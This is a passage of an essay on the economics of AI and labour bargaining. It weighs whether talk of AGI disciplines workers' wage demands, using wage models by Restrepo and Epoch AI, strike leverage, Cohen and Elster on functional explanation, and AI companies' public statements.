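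Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. People who knew the subject well got more work out of each instruction and succeeded more often. But on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers, though those in other occupations may have chosen easier tasks. If the result holds for harder tasks, a firm can negotiate with its programmers knowing that an accountant with an agent could do some of their work. The programmers would then face a real threat even if no program could do their whole job.

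Most firms have changed much less than Anthropic. In the speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cited a government survey in which 17 per cent of American businesses used AI in December 2025, and about 30 per cent of those with more than 250 employees. Federal Reserve staff had halved the time needed to update hundreds of databases. But many firms were still experimenting, and manufacturers that adopt a new technology often become less productive before they become more so. In a New York Fed survey, far more of the firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to cut them. Those figures are about a year old, but *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, still saw no significant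 impact on the American labour market in July 2026.

A lack of AI lay-offs doesn't show that the threat of replacement is empty. Lay-offs would be rare if AI couldn't do the jobs, but also if it could and workers gave way to the threat, since employers would then have no need to carry it out.

### Empty threats and real ones

In one version of the discipline argument, AI can't do the work, but workers don't know what the software is worth to their employer, so they give way to a bluff. Monroe, Doctorow, Bender and Hanna mostly argue this. Their version weakens as AI improves, because an employer whose software works is no longer bluffing. The bluff would not last long if AI stopped improving either, because workers would notice that they still had their jobs, as the radiologists Hinton expected AI to replace could by 2022. In one of Barr's scenarios, AI stalls for lack of data, electricity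 or capital and ends up as something like email, which everyone uses and few people fear.

In the other version, the threat is real and grows stronger as AI improves, because better software is worth more to an employer who can't reach an agreement with the staff. But once the software is worth more to the employer than a worker at the lowest wage she would accept, the employer replaces her instead of using the threat to discipline her. Employers would therefore have the most power over people whose jobs AI can almost do.

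These versions call for opposite advice. If the threat is empty, Maria should ignore it and ask for her rise. But in the earlier bargaining example the threat is real. A worker who insists on 70 a day leaves the firm with 30, and if it could earn 45 from a machine, it will replace her. Telling her that AI is a sham would harm her. She would gain more from a contract or law that limits the machine's use.

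### Wages when computers can do any job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would happen to wages if AI kept improving until it could do everything people do at work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

Restrepo's model assumes that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, could do each kind of work, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. Using compute for one job always means not using it for another. Patients may want a human therapist or nurse, but Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute could make up for the missing human touch.

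If a computer can do a worker's job, no employer will pay her more than the compute would cost. Suppose it takes 2,000 units of compute to replace an hour of Maria's ordinary calls, and each unit could produce half a cent of output elsewhere. Her wage for that work can't rise above $10 an hour. If she can also settle disputes, which would take 4,000 units an hour, she should do only that and earn $20. In general,

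wage = A × C,

where A is what a unit of compute can produce and C is the compute needed to replace the worker at the task that is hardest for a computer. The whole economy produces A × (Q + H), where Q is all the compute there is and H is all human work, measured by the compute needed to replace it. Q keeps growing and H doesn't, so wages stop rising while output continues to grow. Labour's share of income can be no more than H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero.

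On Restrepo's figures, this limit may be far off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. But compute is growing fast, and a program may need far less of it than a brain for the same job.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AGI, produce what they produced before and be better off. Some groups could still lose a great deal. Automation comes gradually if compute is scarce. But if compute is plentiful and methods for using it are scarce, firms automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and people with no other task to move to lose much of their pay at once. Until then,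 workers whose tasks nobody can yet automate may earn large premiums. A forecast of AGI gives them a reason to ask for more now, which is the opposite of premise 3.

Nobody bargains in this model. Workers earn what they add to output, and their pay is limited by computers that exist and work. Fear of automation doesn't affect wages here, so the model can't show that a promise lowers them.

An essay published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, is much gloomier. It estimates a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence, the least a person can live on, within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is explicit. It starts from a standard formula for output,

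Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A now stands for the level of technology, L is labour, K is buildings and equipment, and W is land, which nobody can make more of. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. Each worker's wage is what one more worker would add to output.

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AGI increases the supply of labour tenfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 per cent. If buildings and equipment also grow tenfold, wages fall by only 21 per cent, and a 26 per cent rise in productivity from better technology would make up the loss. Epoch AI expects better technology to keep wages up for a while, perhaps for many years after AGI arrives, but it can't do so for ever. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving,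 the value of labour depends on scarce land and energy. Owners of computers might then outbid farmers for land, and a person might not earn enough to buy food.

Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, namely the work where their disadvantage relative to machines is smallest. Epoch AI accepts this but points out that it guarantees only a job at some wage, which could be too low to live on.

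The two accounts differ mainly over land. Restrepo's workers can withdraw into their own zone only if they don't have to compete with computers for land and energy. He concedes this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. He argues that even if it didn't, wages and rents combined would not fall. Wages alone still could, however, which would hurt people who own no land. Neither account implies that people must starve, since they could live on dividends, benefits or charity, but they would then depend on whoever controlled those.

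### Why a strike would lose its force

Workers on strike put pressure on an employer by withholding output, but Restrepo concludes that after AGI "we would not be missed". Suppose that before AGI an economy's output is the square root of the product of compute and labour, and that it has 100 units of each, so it produces 100. If half the workers stop, output falls by 29 per cent, and if they all stop, it falls to zero. After AGI, output is the sum of compute and labour. With 10,000 units of compute and 100 of labour, a strike by every worker would reduce output by about 1 per cent, while the strikers would lose all their pay.

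The dockworkers and Hyundai's workers could hurt their employers because no machine was ready to replace them. With AGI and enough robots, neither employer would have lost much. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that democracy also depends on the economy's need for the population, and that people without economic leverage may lose their political influence.

Automation could make strikes more powerful before it makes them useless. As long as one essential task still needs people, those who do it can block everything that depends on it. If software did all of a country's office work, the electricians who maintain its data centres would have a very strong bargaining position until robots could replace them.

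Some work might stay with people for good. Restrepo calls a task supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and his examples include hospitality, the arts and the work of judges. People may keep such jobs because they do them cheaply enough that using compute instead isn't worthwhile. But their pay still can't rise above the cost of automating the work, and a strike in these jobs would not stop the economy growing.

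Employers can't threaten to use a machine, however cheap, if customers insist on a person or the law requires one. Epoch AI lists both among the reasons wages might stay high, along with people's reluctance to trust AGI with management and government. But people who have lost other jobs would apply for those reserved for humans and push down the pay, unless something such as a licence limited their numbers. Workers would have the most bargaining power if their reserved work was also essential. If a human inspector had to approve every batch of medicine, for example, inspectors could stop production by striking, though their employers would then have a strong reason to press for the rule's repeal.

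### Explaining a promise by its effects

According to Premise 4, employers and AI companies make or keep up the promise of AGI because it weakens workers. This is a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or lasts by its effects. Biologists often use such explanations, for example when they say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that Marx's main claims about history also take this form. On his reading, a society has the economic structure it has because that structure helps its productive powers develop.

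Jon Elster, a social theorist, objected that biologists can explain a trait by its benefits because natural selection connects the two. Birds have light bones because those with heavier bones flew less well and left fewer offspring. Society has no general equivalent of natural selection, so anyone who explains a practice by its benefits has to show how those benefits keep it going. Otherwise, a writer could explain anything by finding somebody who gains from it. Cohen replied that people can have good evidence for a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists did before Darwin. The evidence would be that the practice appears where it would have the effect and not elsewhere.

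The promise of AGI does not obviously fit such a pattern. If it served to discipline workers, it should be most common in a boom, when workers are scarce and confident. Talk of AGI surged after ChatGPT came out and kept growing as the American labour market cooled, which suggests that it followed the technology more than employers' need to discipline workers.

Elster's demand for a mechanism is also hard to meet. Somebody might plan the effect, but then it would simply be intended. Managers might find that staff ask for less after a speech about AI, and so give more of them. That would explain why employers repeat the promise but not why AI companies make it. Or investors might favour companies whose promises frightened workers, but an AI company earns nothing when Maria drops her request for a rise. It may even lose a sale, since lower wages make replacing workers less attractive, so it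 should want wages to be high.

This objection is weaker for a company such as Amazon, which sells AI and also employs a huge number of people, or for an investor who owns shares in both AI sellers and large employers. But critics would still have to show that the gain from timid workers sustains the promise, not just that someone gains from workers' timidity.

### What AI companies say they want

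Investors hear a great deal about wages. In August 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (Nolan, 2026) described a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. A total addressable market is what a company would earn in a year if it captured every possible sale, and Anthropic reportedly based the figure on all the work AI could do. Alex Brunicki, an investor at the venture capital firm Backed VC, told Nolan that for products that do a whole job, the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year, or 0.2 per cent of the reported market. Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the number absurd, and Brunicki thought professional investors would read it as a kind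 of mission statement.

The pitch is strong evidence that AI companies expect to make money by replacing paid work, but not that they want the remaining workers to be cheaper.

Competition is another motive. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and others its conduct affects. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, concludes that the core of the business plan is AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company in that race would pursue AGI even if AGI had no effect on workers' pay demands.

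Dario Amodei's warnings are awkward for premise 4. By his own account, he predicted that AI could displace half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs in one to five years. Luka's article gives the figure as half of all white-collar jobs. Amodei also agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he denied trying to be a "prophet of doom" and said he wanted governments and businesses to have time to adapt. He suggested that if job losses proved lasting, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) announced a policy framework for job displacement and promised substantial money to support it.

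In that framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "We are not seeking job displacement", and proposed different measures for different levels of unemployment. If about 10 per cent of people were out of work, it would support automatic extensions of unemployment benefits and government rules to slow displacement. It wanted those rules to cover every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others.

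Longer unemployment benefits would make workers less afraid of dismissal, and a basic income would help them stay on strike longer, so it would be odd for a company that wanted frightened workers to ask for either.

It is easy to support these measures in public, though, and Congress may never pass them. According to Fortune, Anthropic committed $200 million, which is little more than a day's revenue at the rate it had reached by July. Amodei also acknowledged that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want the same output from fewer people, even if it can steer others towards doing more with their existing staff. A warning about mass job losses may also be marketing, as Blix and Glimmer's cynic would say. A company could make frightening forecasts for any of these reasons without wanting workers to be afraid.

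### Evidence of purpose, use and side effect

Public statements can't settle what AI companies and employers intend, because a company that did want to frighten workers would hardly announce it. Other evidence could distinguish the possibilities:

| Evidence | Discipline is the purpose | Employers exploit the promise | Discipline is a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' private papers on publicity | They list lower pay demands or weaker unions as a goal | They discuss sales, funding or safety | They discuss sales, funding or safety |
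| When managers mention AI to staff | They may follow material that AI companies wrote for the purpose | Mostly before pay talks and union votes | When the technology or the news changes |
| Workers whose managers never mention AI | They ask for less if the publicity reaches them | They ask for as much as before | They ask for less after alarming news |

Researchers could gather evidence on managers with surveys like Bronfenbrenner's, asking negotiators for copies of what employers told staff and the dates they said it. To find out how workers respond when their managers say nothing, they could repeat Golin and Rauh's experiment and then track participants' actual pay requests for a year. Companies' private papers are harder to get and would probably come from a court case or a former employee. A single careless email would not be enough to establish a company's intent, since large companies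 employ people with different motives.

It would also help to see what a company does when frightening workers conflicts with another of its aims. McCrory's finding that AI had no significant effect on the labour market is a small example. It undercut his chief executive's warnings, so a company trying to keep workers afraid would have had a reason to discourage him from publishing it. But the finding could also reassure legislators who might otherwise tax or regulate Anthropic, so its publication is weak evidence of what the company wants workers to believe.
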